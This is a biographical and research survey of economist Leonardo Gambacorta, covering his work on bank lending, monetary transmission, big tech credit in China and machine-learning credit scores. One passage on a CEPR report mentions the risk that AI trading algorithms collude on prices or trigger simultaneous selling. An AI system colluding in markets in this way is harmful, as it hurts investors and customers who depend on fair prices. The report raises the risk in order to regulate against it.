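# Leonardo Gambacorta: career and research at the Bank of Italy and the Bank for International Settlements

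## Education, posts and collaborators

Leonardo Gambacorta is an Italian economist who heads the Emerging Markets unit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland. He previously worked at the Bank of Italy, and he became known for studying how changes in interest rates affect bank lending. He has also written about lending by technology companies since 2019 and about the economic effects of generative AI since 2024.

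A central bank sets the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that influences most others. When it raises that rate, banks pay more to borrow, charge more for loans and may lend less. Firms and households then spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Economists call this sequence monetary transmission. Its strength differs between countries, and even between banks in the same country, so a central bank with an inflation target needs to estimate it. Its research department produces these estimates, along with forecasts and briefings for the people who set the rate.

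Central banks own the BIS, hold part of their reserves with it and send their governors to its meetings, but it sets no policy rate. Gambacorta has held his BIS posts in its Monetary and Economic Department, which does economic research and also staffs committees of central bankers and supervisors. Gaston Gelos, the department's deputy head, leads policy analysis and oversees the secretariats of several committees, according to *Gaston Gelos*, a profile from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Claudio Borio, a co-author of Gambacorta's, became head of the department in 2013 after directing research and statistics there and running the secretariats of two committees, according to the Cato Institute's *Claudio Borio*.

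The department releases much of its research first as working papers, which authors put out before a journal has accepted them or without submitting them to one. A BIS working paper presents its authors' views and does not commit the bank to them.

### From Warwick to Basel

Gambacorta took an MSc in economics at the University of Warwick and a PhD in economics at the University of Pavia. His entry in RePEc, a database of economics papers, dates the doctorate to 1999. In 1997 Warwick published his working paper on the best monetary policy for a currency union whose members have different credit markets. The Bank of Italy released its own version in 1998, and in 1999 it released another of his papers, on which institutions would suit such a union. Both questions had practical importance because Italy and ten other countries adopted the euro in January 1999.

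It is less clear when he joined the Bank of Italy. His official biography, the BIS's *Leonardo Gambacorta* page, gives no start date. One of RePEc's records of the Warwick paper lists "Banca d'Italia" in the author field. He may already have been on the bank's staff and typed his employer under his name, but a cataloguing slip is weak evidence. His first job there is better documented. According to an undated speaker profile, New Economic Thinking's *Leonardo Gambacorta*, he started as a financial analyst in the Supervision Department of the bank's Milan branch. Supervisors check whether individual banks are sound. In his research papers of the early 2000s, he also studied banks individually, to see which react most to a change in the policy rate.

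In 2002–03 he was a visiting scholar at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, which in 2004 issued his paper on how banks set interest rates. Back at the Bank of Italy, he headed the Banking Sector Unit from 2004 to 2006 and the Money and Credit Unit from 2007 to 2009. His BIS biography places both units in the Research Department. His New Economic Thinking profile, written while he headed the Money and Credit Unit, places that unit in an Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy Department and refers to the "former" Research Department, so the bank had apparently reorganised by then. The profile also announced a talk on how monetary policy could help contain a credit crunch, in which he planned to use the latest results of the euro area's bank lending survey.

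He joined the BIS as Head of Monetary Policy, a post he held from 2010 to 2012. Regulators were then rewriting the rules on bank capital after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and he took part in that work. RePEc lists a 2010 paper with Borio and others on countercyclical buffers, the extra capital that banks build up in good years and may run down in bad ones. It also lists a 2011 paper with nine co-authors on the long-term economic impact of the new rules, known as Basel III.

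The official biography lists no post for him between 2012 and 2014. He continued to publish BIS working papers, four in 2013 and two in 2014, so he probably stayed at the BIS in some other role. He was Research Adviser from 2014 to 2018 and Head of Innovation and the Digital Economy from 2019 to 2024.

He then moved to his present post, running the Emerging Markets unit, which covers economies such as Brazil and India that are poorer than the United States or western Europe but have sizeable financial markets. Fabrizio Zampolli ran the unit from 2022 to 2024, according to the BIS's *Fabrizio Zampolli* page. Gambacorta's page doesn't give a starting date, but *Artificial Intelligence and the economy* (Gambacorta, 2025), his slides for a conference in Hong Kong on 10 April, already lists his new title. Some of his publications since then are closely related to the unit's work, including a 2025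 bulletin on Africa's trade, a 2026 bulletin on AI in emerging market economies, and a 2026 volume on climate change and African central banks.

Some websites continued to use Gambacorta's old title, head of the innovation unit. The World Bank used it in May 2025, a month after the Hong Kong slides. Pages about him at VoxChina, a website for research on the Chinese economy, and the University of Michigan still used it in April 2026 and July 2026.

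### The innovation unit and the BIS Innovation Hub

Gambacorta's papers from 2019 to 2024 are the best guide to what the innovation unit studied. Many are about lending by large technology companies. Others deal with payments, including Brazil's instant payment system Pix and the spread of QR codes, and with digital currencies that central banks might issue. He and his co-authors examined who buys cryptocurrencies and when, and why people borrow through decentralised finance, where software on a blockchain replaces the lender. They also wrote about cyber attacks on financial firms, central banks' use of big data and, in the later years, AI.

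Most of this work applied fairly traditional empirical economics to new subjects. A typical example is a 2020 paper in which Gambacorta, Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and Ouarda Merrouche used British data to study whether admission to a regulatory sandbox helps a firm raise money. In a sandbox, a regulator lets young firms try out financial products under supervision.

The BIS Innovation Hub is separate from Gambacorta's unit, despite the similar name. The Hub develops and tests financial technology with central banks, while his unit did research inside the Monetary and Economic Department. The head of the Hub, a post Gambacorta did not hold, sits on the bank's Executive Committee. Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli, who came from the International Monetary Fund, took that job on 1 March 2026, according to the BIS's *Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli* page.

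### The CEPR fellowship and the report on AI in finance

Gambacorta is also a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists with offices in London and Paris. CEPR explains that its fellows remain at their home institutions. An appointments committee under the Centre's president selects them, and they belong to programme areas by subject, according to *Centre for Economic Policy Research*, a description by EABCN, a network of researchers on the euro area's business cycle. Most members are university economists, but staff of central banks and international organisations can join. Through his fellowship, most of Gambacorta's recent BIS working papers also appear as CEPR discussion papers.

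Gambacorta wrote his longest work on AI in finance with Thierry Foucault of HEC Paris, Wei Jiang of Emory University and Xavier Vives of IESE Business School. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025), published by CEPR, covers banks and central banks, then securities markets, then the running of companies. It is the seventh volume in a series from IESE's Banking Initiative, which the bank Citi supports. Gambacorta presented the part on the financial sector and its regulation at the launch conference in Barcelona in March 2025. The recommendations are the four authors' own, because CEPR takes no institutional position on economic policy.

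The summary by the business school IESE, *How artificial intelligence is transforming finance* (2025), argues that AI models judge borrowers considerably better than traditional credit scores do, which speeds up loan decisions and opens credit to people whom banks would otherwise turn away. The same models may treat some borrowers unfairly, or let a lender work out the highest price each customer will pay. In securities markets, if many firms trade on similar models, they may all sell at once and could turn a small fall in prices into a crash.

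Several of the recommendations follow from that last danger. The authors want safety standards and systematic tests for trading algorithms, partly to prevent the algorithms from colluding on prices. They propose that regulators identify the AI systems that matter to the whole financial system, much as they already do with the largest banks, and that governments consider agencies like Britain's AI Security Institute to set standards and run the tests. They also suggest that a human should be able to step in when software automatically carries out agreements known as smart contracts. Researchers can check the credit-scoring claim against loan records, and Gambacorta has studied such records himself. The authors are more cautious about the market-wide dangers, which they say could happen.

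### The publication record

In August 2026 the BIS listed 123 of Gambacorta's publications with the bank and 140 published elsewhere. In June 2026 CitEc, a service that counts citations among the works in RePEc, listed 94 articles, 208 papers, 5 books and 4 chapters by him, with 8,139 citations. His h-index was 43, meaning that 43 of his works had at least 43 citations each. RePEc ranks him among the top 5% of its authors on most measures.

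These totals overstate the number of separate studies. A paper on global liquidity flows that he wrote with Stefan Avdjiev, Linda Goldberg and Stefano Schiaffi came out in five working-paper series in 2025 (those of the BIS, the Bank of Italy, CEPR, the NBER and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York) and then in a journal in 2026. His RePEc list also wrongly includes a 2025 paper on bonds and exchange rates whose only named authors are Andreas Schrimpf and Markus Sihvonen. EconPapers' *Details about Leonardo Gambacorta* is a better measure of his pace because it groups the versions of a paper together. It lists 14 working papers for 2024, nearly all of them with co-authors.

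RePEc also runs a service that announces new working papers by field, and its listings show when Gambacorta's research changed subject. By the end of August 2026, the service had announced 211 of his papers, many in more than one field.

| Field | Papers announced | First announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary economics | 55 | January 2006 |
| Banking | 109 | July 2006 |
| Payment systems and financial technology | 52 | October 2017 |
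| Big data | 11 | January 2020 |
| Artificial intelligence | 17 | May 2024 |

The 2017 paper under payments was an outlier. The next one came in April 2019, the year he took over the innovation unit, and from 2020 there were between six and nine every year. Ten of the 17 AI announcements date from the first eight months of 2026, after he had left that unit, though some of those are second versions of the same study. May 2024 is a little late as a starting point for his AI work, since a 2019 paper of his had already tested machine learning, the family of methods behind today's AI, for scoring borrowers.

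### Collaborators

Almost all of the working papers Gambacorta wrote alone date from 2005 or earlier. Since then he has worked with co-authors, who changed as he moved between posts.

At the Bank of Italy, Gambacorta worked most regularly with Paolo Emilio Mistrulli. Their joint work began in 2003 with a study of whether a bank's capital affects its lending, and they later examined how banks set loan rates after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. They also studied mutual guarantee schemes, through which small firms vouch for one another's loans. A 2005 paper he wrote with Luigi Guiso and Luca Casolaro connects the growth of household lending in Italy with regulation and with the ways lenders enforce repayment. He later worked with Guiso, Mistrulli and others on a study of what it costs mortgage customers when banks steer them towards particular loans.

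From 2007, Gambacorta worked with Yener Altunbas and David Marques-Ibanez on two related topics: securitisation, and whether low interest rates lead banks to take more risk. In securitisation, a bank sells its loans on to investors. A bank that can do this depends less on deposits, so a change in the policy rate may affect its lending less. They wrote these papers over a period that included the financial crisis and Gambacorta's move to Basel.

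At the BIS, Gambacorta often worked with senior colleagues. He, Borio and Boris Hofmann studied how interest rates affect banks' profits, and he and Borio studied whether rate cuts still increase lending when rates are already very low. He also worked with Hofmann and Gert Peersman to measure the effects of the other tools central banks used once their rates were near zero. He and Hyun Song Shin wrote about bank capital and why banks pay dividends when they could keep the money as capital. Shin also co-wrote the 2019 paper that began Gambacorta's work on technology companies as lenders.

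Gambacorta's work on newer topics brought new collaborators. Jon Frost and Cornelli helped him build an international database of lending by financial technology firms and big techs, while Yiping Huang and Han Qiu co-wrote his studies using Chinese loan data. Doerr worked with him on central banks' use of big data and then on AI and inflation. Iñaki Aldasoro began working with him on cyber risk in 2020 and later moved to AI. Tommaso Oliviero, who had worked with him on an older project about the pay of bank chief executives, joined him from 2024 on surveys of how households use generative AI.

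These groups of collaborators overlap. In 2026, Cornelli and Hofmann, collaborators from different periods, joined Gambacorta and Michael Brei for a paper on how digital banking and social media affect the interest rates savers get on deposits. More than twenty years earlier, he had studied at the NBER how banks set interest rates.

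## How banks pass on monetary policy: studies from 1997 to 2018

A currency union has one policy rate, but bank lending may react to it much more strongly in one member country than in another. In his 1997 Warwick paper, Gambacorta examined what the central bank should do in that case. Suppose that a rise of one percentage point cuts lending by 3% in one country and by 1% in its neighbour. A small rise is enough to slow inflation that starts in the first country, but inflation that starts in the neighbour requires a large rise, which hurts borrowers in the first country. Average inflation across the union could be the same in both cases, so a central bank that watches only the average may choose the wrong rate.

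To set policy better, a central bank has to know how much responses to it differ and why. Gambacorta spent much of the next two decades looking for the reasons, mainly in banks' balance sheets. He found that even within Italy, some banks cut their lending sharply after a rate rise while others hardly reacted.

### The bank lending channel

Economists call one explanation the bank lending channel. When the policy rate rises, other investments pay more, so some depositors withdraw money to buy them. The bank can make up for the lost deposits by selling securities or by borrowing, usually through bonds. But deposit insurance doesn't protect bondholders, and they can't easily judge the quality of the bank's loans, so they ask for extra interest, especially from banks that look risky. A bank with few securities to sell and little capital to absorb losses therefore pays more to replace its deposits,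 and it lends less or charges borrowers more.

The extra interest is essential to the argument because the channel works only if the bond market is imperfect. According to Gambacorta and Mistrulli's *Bank Capital and Lending Behavior* (2003), the economists Christina and David Romer objected in 1990 that a bank able to issue bonds without limit could replace its deposits and carry on lending.

It is also hard to see in national statistics. A higher policy rate makes borrowing less attractive, so firms ask for fewer loans while banks may be offering fewer, and total lending falls either way. The difference matters to a central bank because stronger banks would help if supply were the problem, but would do little if firms had stopped asking for loans.

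In the 1990s, Anil Kashyap and Jeremy Stein separated loan supply from loan demand by comparing American banks. If the customers of a weak bank and a strong bank want to cut their borrowing by the same amount, any difference in lending must come from supply. Researchers usually sort banks by size, capital and liquidity (the share of cash and securities in their assets). The method's weak point is the assumption that demand changes equally at both banks, an issue that comes up in nearly all of Gambacorta's work on the subject.

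### Bank capital and lending in Italy

Gambacorta and Mistrulli applied this method to bank capital in *Does bank capital affect lending behavior* (Gambacorta and Mistrulli, 2004). The estimates below come from the February 2003 draft, not the published journal article. Gambacorta and Mistrulli used quarterly supervisory reports from 1992 to 2001 for 556 banks, which accounted for 82% of Italian bank credit. Of these, 401 were cooperative banks, small institutions that lend mainly to their own members.

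Earlier studies had measured capital as a share of total assets. Gambacorta and Mistrulli used excess capital, the amount a bank holds above the legal minimum, because the minimum already depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Leaving out the time lags, they estimated this equation:

loan growth = a + (β + γX) × change in policy rate + (δ + τX) × GDP growth + φM + other controls

Here *a* is the bank's own average growth rate and *X* is its excess capital compared with the average bank, for which *X* is zero. So β is the average bank's reaction to the policy rate, and a positive γ means that extra capital weakens that reaction. *M* is the cost to banks when rates rise and they must pay more on deposits before they can charge more on long-term loans.

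The table gives the long-run percentage change in lending after a one-percentage-point rise in the policy rate. "Well capitalised" banks are the top tenth by excess capital, and "poorly capitalised" banks are the bottom tenth.

| Banks | Average | Well capitalised | Poorly capitalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Cooperative | −1.8 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Other | −0.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

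Among the other banks, neither the average figure nor the one for well-capitalised banks is statistically different from zero. Those banks could apparently borrow to offset the effects of a rate rise, as the theory predicts. The cooperatives couldn't do so as easily, even when they had plenty of capital.

The cost *M* is part of a separate mechanism, the bank capital channel. Higher rates reduce a bank's profits and therefore its capital. If the bank cannot easily sell new shares, it has to lend less to stay above the legal minimum for capital. This would happen even if the bond market were perfect. An increase in *M* equal to 0.01% of total assets lowered loan growth by about 1%. The effect was about twice as large for cooperatives as for other banks. Long-term loans made up a larger share of cooperatives' lending, and cooperatives may have used derivatives less to protect themselves.

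Banks with more capital also lent more steadily over the business cycle. When GDP rose by 1%, lending rose by 0.3% at well-capitalised banks and by 0.9% at poorly capitalised ones. Gambacorta and Mistrulli think that banks with more capital are more cautious and choose safer borrowers, who get into less trouble in a recession. This is plausible, but it makes the rest of the study harder to interpret, because if cautious managers hold more capital and also choose steadier customers, the customers may account for part of the apparent effect of capital.

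The study's weakest point is the assumption in Gambacorta and Mistrulli's theoretical model that every bank faces the same demand for loans. They checked whether the three national variables in the equation (GDP, inflation and the policy rate) had missed something that affected all banks in a given quarter, and the coefficient on capital and the policy rate changed only from 8.0 to 7.4. But that check can't detect a fall in demand concentrated among the customers of weak banks.

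Another test by Gambacorta and Mistrulli may not avoid the problem either. Italian supervisors could order a risky bank to hold more capital than the usual minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets, and lending at banks given such orders was about 20% lower after two years. Gambacorta and Mistrulli treat the orders as outside shocks, but supervisors gave them to banks with bad loans, poor liquidity or poor organisation, which might well have shrunk anyway.

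### Which banks shield their customers

Interest rates are another way to separate supply from demand. Banks have no reason to charge more when customers want fewer loans, but a bank that is short of funds will raise its loan rates. In *How Do Banks Set Interest Rates?* (Gambacorta, 2004), written at the NBER, he compared the rates that 73 Italian banks charged on short-term loans and paid on current accounts between 1993 and 2001. These banks accounted for over 70% of lending in Italy.

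He used an error correction model, which assumes that a bank's rate has a stable long-run relationship with the policy rate and measures how quickly the bank's rate returns to that relationship. When the policy rate rose by one percentage point, the average bank raised its loan rate by about half a point at once, about 0.9 points within a quarter, and the full point in the long run. Rates on current accounts rose by only about 0.7 points, even in the long run.

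Banks had also become faster at passing on rate changes. For 1986 to 1993, Carlo Cottarelli and colleagues had found that loan rates rose by only 0.2 points immediately and 0.6 after three months. Gambacorta attributes the change to stronger competition after Italy's 1993 banking law, which let banks enter lines of business previously closed to them.

The differences between banks were largest at the start. Banks with little excess capital immediately passed on 0.56 points of a one-point rise, while banks with a lot passed on 0.31. Liquidity had a smaller effect (0.48 against 0.42). By the end of the next quarter, the figures for capital were 0.91 and 0.85, too close to count as different. On a loan of €100,000, the initial gap of a quarter of a point costs a customer of the bank with less capital about €60 over three months. The journal version, *How do banks set interest rates?* (Gambacorta,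 2008), also concludes that the differences are short-lived.

For current accounts, capital made no difference, probably because deposit insurance protects most savers whichever bank they choose. But banks that relied heavily on bonds immediately passed on 0.51 points to depositors, compared with 0.40 for banks that relied mainly on deposits. A bank that already pays market rates on its bonds has more reason to compete for deposits.

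Bank size never mattered, unlike in the American research. Gambacorta attributes this to the close ties between small Italian banks and small firms, and notes that a study he had co-written found no role for size in France, Germany or Spain either. His sample can't settle the question, though, because it left out cooperative banks, for which the Bank of Italy had no interest-rate data, and its "small" banks had average assets of €1.6 billion. Gambacorta and Mistrulli had found that cooperatives reacted most strongly to monetary policy, so the short-lived differences in the interest-rate study may be smaller than those in the whole banking system.

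Studying loan prices still requires the assumption that different banks have similar customers. In this sample the well-capitalised banks charged slightly more for loans, 9.7% on average against 9.4%, and Gambacorta suggests that they needed their capital because their borrowers were riskier. This is hard to reconcile with the view in his paper with Mistrulli that banks with more capital choose safer borrowers. The two samples differ, and both statements could be true, but together they make it difficult to treat a bank's capital as unrelated to its customers.

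### Relationship lending in a crisis

In the interest-rate study, banks with a large share of long-term loans immediately passed on only 0.38 points of a one-point rise, against 0.52 at banks with a small share, a result that anticipated his later work. A bank that expects to keep a customer for years can in effect insure the customer against rate changes, by charging a little less when market rates are high and earning the money back when they are low.

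*Relationship and Transaction Lending in a Crisis* (Bolton, Freixas and colleagues, 2016), which Gambacorta and Mistrulli co-wrote, examines whether such insurance still works when a customer needs it. In its model, a relationship bank collects information about a firm over time. This costs money, so in normal times the bank charges a higher spread (the margin over its own cost of funds) than a transaction bank, which doesn't collect this information. In a crisis, the relationship bank can tell which of its customers are still profitable and renews their loans on better terms than a transaction bank would offer.

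A simplified version shows who should choose which. Let *q* be the chance of a crisis in any year, *s* the extra interest a firm pays its relationship bank in a normal year, and *b* what steadier credit saves the firm in a crisis year, with *s* and *b* as percentages of the loan. The relationship is worth having if

q × b > (1 − q) × s

With invented numbers, if a crisis comes one year in ten and the extra interest is half a percentage point, *b* has to be more than 4.5% of the loan to justify the extra interest. A firm that would go bankrupt if its bank refused to renew its loan would be willing to pay that interest, while one with plenty of cash would do better to take the cheaper loan.

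Bolton and colleagues tested the model on data from Italy's credit register, which records loans by borrower and by bank, from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Many Italian firms borrow from several banks at once, so researchers can compare how different banks treat the same firm while its need for credit is the same. They found that relationship banks had charged a higher spread before the crisis, offered better terms for continued lending once it began, and suffered fewer defaults.

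They take the lower default rate as evidence that relationship banks knew their borrowers better. The evidence is good in one respect, because firms that expect trouble have the most to gain from a relationship bank, and those banks might therefore have had more defaults. The weakest assumption is that the banks' information explains the whole difference. Better terms also help a firm survive, so some firms may have avoided default because their bank was lenient, whatever it knew about them. Gambacorta returned to these relationships in a 2025 paper on how banks' use of AI affects them.

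### Low interest rates and risk

The policy rate may also influence how risky banks' loans are. When safe investments pay very little, banks may look for higher returns in riskier ones. Low rates also raise property and share prices, which makes borrowers look safer than they are. In *Does monetary policy affect bank risk-taking?*, released by the BIS in 2010, Altunbas, Gambacorta and Marques-Ibanez concluded that a long period of unusually low rates had contributed to bank risk. The main objection is that a weak economy could explain both the low rates and the bank risk, because it leads central banks to cut rates and makes loans go bad even when banks have been careful. The reply is that a rate counts as unusually low only if it is below the level that economic conditions justify, which excludes an ordinary cut in a recession, and that central banks don't set rates to suit any one bank.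 This answers much of the objection, provided that economists can identify that level. If the central bank had foreseen trouble that their estimate didn't reflect, the low rate would still be partly a response to risk.

### Capital, funding costs and loan growth

After the crisis, central banks wanted banks to lend more, and supervisors wanted them to be safer. These aims can conflict, because a weak bank can improve its capital ratio by making fewer loans. In *Why bank capital matters for monetary policy* (working paper 2016, journal version 2018), Gambacorta and Shin argue that both aims require banks to have more capital.

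Gambacorta and Shin studied 105 large banks from 14 advanced economies between 1994 and 2012. These banks held over 70% of the world's banking assets at the end of 2008. Allowing for differences between banks and in economic conditions, they estimated that a bank whose ratio of equity to total assets was one percentage point higher paid about 4 basis points less for its debt, and that its lending grew 0.6 percentage points faster per year. They think the lower cost of debt helps to explain the faster lending growth, because lenders see a bank with more equity as safer and charge it less, so it can borrow more to lend.

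A reduction of four basis points matters because debt makes up about nine-tenths of a bank's funding. For example, a bank with assets of €100 billion, equity of €10 billion and debt of €90 billion at 3% pays €2,700 million a year in interest. If it kept €1 billion of profit instead of paying it out as dividends, and used the money to repay debt, it would owe €89 billion at 2.96% and pay about €2,634 million a year. Of the €66 million saved, €30 million would come from having less debt and €36 million from the lower rate on the rest.

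The saving covers the cost of the extra equity only if shareholders expect a return of 6.6% or less. If they want 10% on the additional €1 billion, the equity costs €100 million a year and the saving covers about two-thirds of it. Gambacorta and Shin's own rough calculation is more favourable. They write that keeping more profit would almost pay for itself, even if equity is quite expensive.

The effect on lending builds up over time. If the same bank has €60 billion of loans, growth of 4.6% a year instead of 4% adds €360 million in the first year. If the difference lasted for five years, the bank would have about €2.1 billion more in loans.

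This example rests on the assumption that extra equity caused the estimated changes, which is the weakest part of the argument. A well-run bank may earn more, and so build up more equity, while also paying less for its debt and finding more good customers. Without controls, differences in leverage (total assets divided by equity) account for only 14% of the variation in banks' average loan growth.

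Michelangeli and Sette (2016), in *How Does Bank Capital Affect the Supply of Mortgages?*, separated loan supply from demand by sending randomised mortgage applications to Italy's main online broker, so that banks with different amounts of capital received comparable requests. Better-capitalised banks were more likely to accept the applications and offered lower rates. Differences in customers can't explain this result, whereas Gambacorta's early studies had to assume that such differences didn't matter. Bank capital itself wasn't randomised, so good management could still explain part of the result.

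A government can't necessarily get the same benefit by demanding more capital. Using data on individual loans, Lé (2017) found that raising capital requirements by one percentage point cut lending by 10%, and that firms could only partly replace the money at other banks. This is compatible with Gambacorta and Shin's result, because they compared banks that had more equity with banks that had less, whereas a higher requirement leaves a bank with less capital above the minimum. In *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital*, Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2025) found that banks offset about half of an increase by letting this surplus shrink instead of issuing new shares.

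Gambacorta and Shin suggest that banks should pay lower dividends and keep the profit as capital. They cite Shin's estimate that the dividends euro area banks had paid since 2007 came to almost half of the retained earnings those banks held at the end of 2013. The banks paid these dividends in years when they were generally thought to be lending too little.

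## Lending by technology companies: studies from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, Gambacorta began publishing research on lending by technology companies. A company that runs an online marketplace or a payment app collects, through its ordinary business, much of the information about a firm that a relationship bank has to spend time and money gathering.

Customers of a shop on Taobao, a marketplace that belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, pay through Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, so Ant knows how much the shop sells each month. MYbank, an online bank that Ant founded in 2015, uses these records to calculate a credit score and lends on that basis, without collateral. *Data vs collateral* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that applying takes three minutes, approval takes one second, and no employee takes part in the decision.

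The platform also makes it easier to collect the debt. Ant can deduct repayments from the shop's takings as they pass through Alipay, while a bank's borrower may keep its money at another bank. Ant can also downgrade a shop that defaults or exclude it from the platform, and a shop that makes most of its sales on Taobao could lose far more from this than the amount of the loan. This threat works even if the owner has no property to pledge.

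### Why technology companies lend

Big techs often enter finance through payments, and some add loans, insurance or savings products later. In *BigTech and the changing structure of financial intermediation* (2019), Frost, Gambacorta and colleagues found that big techs lend more in countries where banks compete less and bank regulation is looser. Weak competition may lead banks to charge high prices and neglect small customers, leaving room for a new lender to serve them better. But loose regulation makes entry easier even for a lender with no particular advantage, so the comparison between countries doesn't show that big techs are good at judging borrowers.

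Loan records are better evidence on that point. In Argentina, Frost and colleagues found that credit scores from Mercado Libre, a Latin American e-commerce company, predicted losses better than a credit bureau's ratings. Mercado Libre also lent to firms that had no bank loans. One co-author, Pablo Zbinden, worked for the company. Its scores had not yet been tested over a full business cycle, so favourable years may have made them look more accurate than they were. Frost and colleagues wrote that it was too early to say how far big techs would expand into finance. Big tech credit already totalled $572 billion in 2019, according to slides by Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2021), also titled *Data vs collateral*.

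### Machine learning and credit scores

Mercado Libre's scores differed from the bureau's because the company had different data and also processed them differently. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues tried to measure these two effects separately in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (2019), which a journal published in 2024. They studied 343,976 personal loans made between May and September 2017 by a Chinese financial technology firm that asked to remain anonymous. They followed repayments until October 2018, and about 22% of the loans defaulted.

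The firm had calculated its credit score by machine learning, using 20 variables that it had selected from about 300. Some came from borrowers' credit cards, such as missed payments and the size of the credit line, and a bank would normally have these too. The non-traditional ones came from phones and online shopping, such as how often a person made calls and how much they spent on Taobao. For comparison, the authors built conventional models of this form:

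probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = βX + δY + μ

*X* is the credit card information, *Y* is the non-traditional information, and μ allows for differences between provinces and months. Each variable has one fixed weight, so a missed payment adds the same amount to *z* for every borrower. Machine learning can capture more complicated patterns. For instance, a missed payment might be a worse sign in someone who has just opened an account.

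The authors measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conventional, credit card data only | 0.594 |
| Conventional, all 20 variables | 0.607 |
| Firm's machine-learning score | 0.639 |

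The new data added 0.013, and the firm's method added another 0.032. Both gains are modest, and even the best model put about 36 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The study tested the conventional models on the same loans used to fit them, which favours those models, while the firm had trained its score on a larger body of data, which favours the score. The firm's staff may also have drawn on their own experience when choosing variables and weights, so some of the 0.032 may be due to human judgement. The firm used the score to decide who got a loan, so the sample excludes people with very low scores. Leaving them out probably hides some of the score's accuracy, because they would have been the easiest to separate from other applicants.

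A harder test came on 17 November 2017, when China's central bank suddenly published draft rules on shadow banking (lending outside the ordinary banking system). The rules cut off an important source of money for financial technology firms. Credit growth in China fell by four percentage points in less than a year, and many borrowers who had expected to renew their loans could not. At the firm in the study, the default rate had risen by three percentage points by the end of December and took about a year to return to its earlier level.

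Before the change, the machine-learning score and the conventional model with all 20 variables were about equally accurate, and most of their advantage over the credit card model came from the non-traditional data. All three became less accurate after the change, but the machine-learning score lost the least accuracy. The conventional models also began to underestimate risk slightly. Among people who later defaulted, the median risk predicted by the 20-variable model fell by 0.6 percentage points from about 24.5%, while the machine-learning score did not shift significantly.

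This result is evidence against a common criticism of machine learning, that it works only while the future resembles the past. The authors suggest that the method may have captured relationships between variables that matter more under stress. A recession might be a harder test, because borrowers would lose jobs and income, whereas here the immediate problem was that lenders ran short of funds.

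More accurate credit scores don't help all borrowers equally. The paper cites research on American mortgages by Andreas Fuster and others, which found that switching from a conventional model to machine learning lowered the estimated risk for about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. This can happen even if a lender leaves race out of its data, because other variables are related to race.

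### House prices and collateral

If platform data can replace collateral, lending should depend less on property prices, which would weaken the financial accelerator. When house prices fall, owners of small firms have less to pledge, so banks lend them less, and the firms cut spending, which can push prices down further. A rise in the policy rate works partly through this process.

Gambacorta and colleagues tested the idea in *Data vs collateral*, whose journal version appeared in 2023. Their sample contains more than two million Chinese firms that borrowed from MYbank between January 2017 and April 2019. About 47,000 of them also had bank loans with collateral, and 120,000 had bank loans without it. Most were tiny: the median firm using MYbank credit had sales of about RMB 3,000 ($425) a month. The authors estimated this equation separately for each type of credit:

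log(credit) = a × log(house prices) + b × log(local GDP) + c × log(sales) + d × log(network score) + firm effect + month effect

House prices and GDP are for the firm's city. The network score measures how well connected a firm is among Alipay's users. The firm effect controls for characteristics of a firm that don't change, such as its location, so the estimates come from changes over time. The coefficient *a* was 0.591 for bank credit with collateral, 0.212 for bank credit without it, and 0.002 for big tech credit.

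Based on these figures, a 10% fall in house prices would change credit to 0.9^a of its original amount. For secured bank credit, this is 0.9^0.591, or about 0.94. The table shows the results alongside the effect of a 10% fall in local GDP.

| Type of credit | Median amount | House prices down 10% | Local GDP down 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, with collateral | RMB 300,000 | −6.0% | 0.0% |
| Bank, without collateral | RMB 60,000 | −2.2% | −1.5% |
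| Big tech | RMB 6,900 | 0.0% | −0.5% |

At the median, the fall in house prices would reduce a firm's secured bank credit by about RMB 18,000, its unsecured bank credit by RMB 1,300, and its credit from MYbank by almost nothing. Unsecured loans may depend on house prices because banks know little about very small firms and treat a rising property market as a sign that local business is good. The small link between big tech credit and local GDP came from shops and restaurants that used Alipay only to take payments; firms that sold online showed no such link. Gambacorta and his co-authors think the link reflects the shops' demand for credit, and it is no longer statistically significant in the journal version.

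The example holds sales constant, which is its main limitation. In a real property slump, customers would probably spend less, so the firms' sales would fall too. MYbank would then lend less, since it uses sales to decide how much to lend. For loans based on a seller's Taobao orders, a 10% fall in sales goes with a fall of about 6% in credit, the same as the fall in secured bank credit when house prices drop by 10%. Big tech credit therefore protects a firm better against a fall in property values than against a fall in its own sales.

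In comments on *Data vs. Collateral*, the economist Thorsten Beck raised the related objection that MYbank's lending may look steady because its borrowers' sales are steady, whatever method the lender uses. *Data vs. Collateral* had partly answered this by comparing loans to firms that borrowed from both MYbank and a traditional bank. Secured bank credit to these firms still followed house prices much more closely than MYbank credit did. The paper also used changes in the amount of land that local governments released for building, which affect house prices but don't depend on firms' demand for loans, and found that only bank credit responded. These checks make it unlikely that differences between customers explain the main result, but they can't rule out that a firm wants different kinds of loan for different purposes, such as a large secured loan to invest when property is booming and a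 small one from MYbank to buy stock.

Wei Jiang, who later co-wrote the CEPR report on AI in finance with Gambacorta, raised a different problem in *A discussion of Data vs. Collateral* (Jiang, 2021). She noted that the sample seemed to include only firms that had already received credit. It therefore shows how much a lender gives to approved borrowers, but not the more important decision of whether to lend to a firm at all. She also argued that the results don't directly test the paper's larger claim. Testing it would require knowing whether firms with access to big tech credit seek fewer secured loans, or whether MYbank lends to firms that banks have rejected for lack of collateral. This is a strong objection to the paper's title. The estimates show that two kinds of credit behave differently, but data replaces collateral only if one kind of credit replaces the other.

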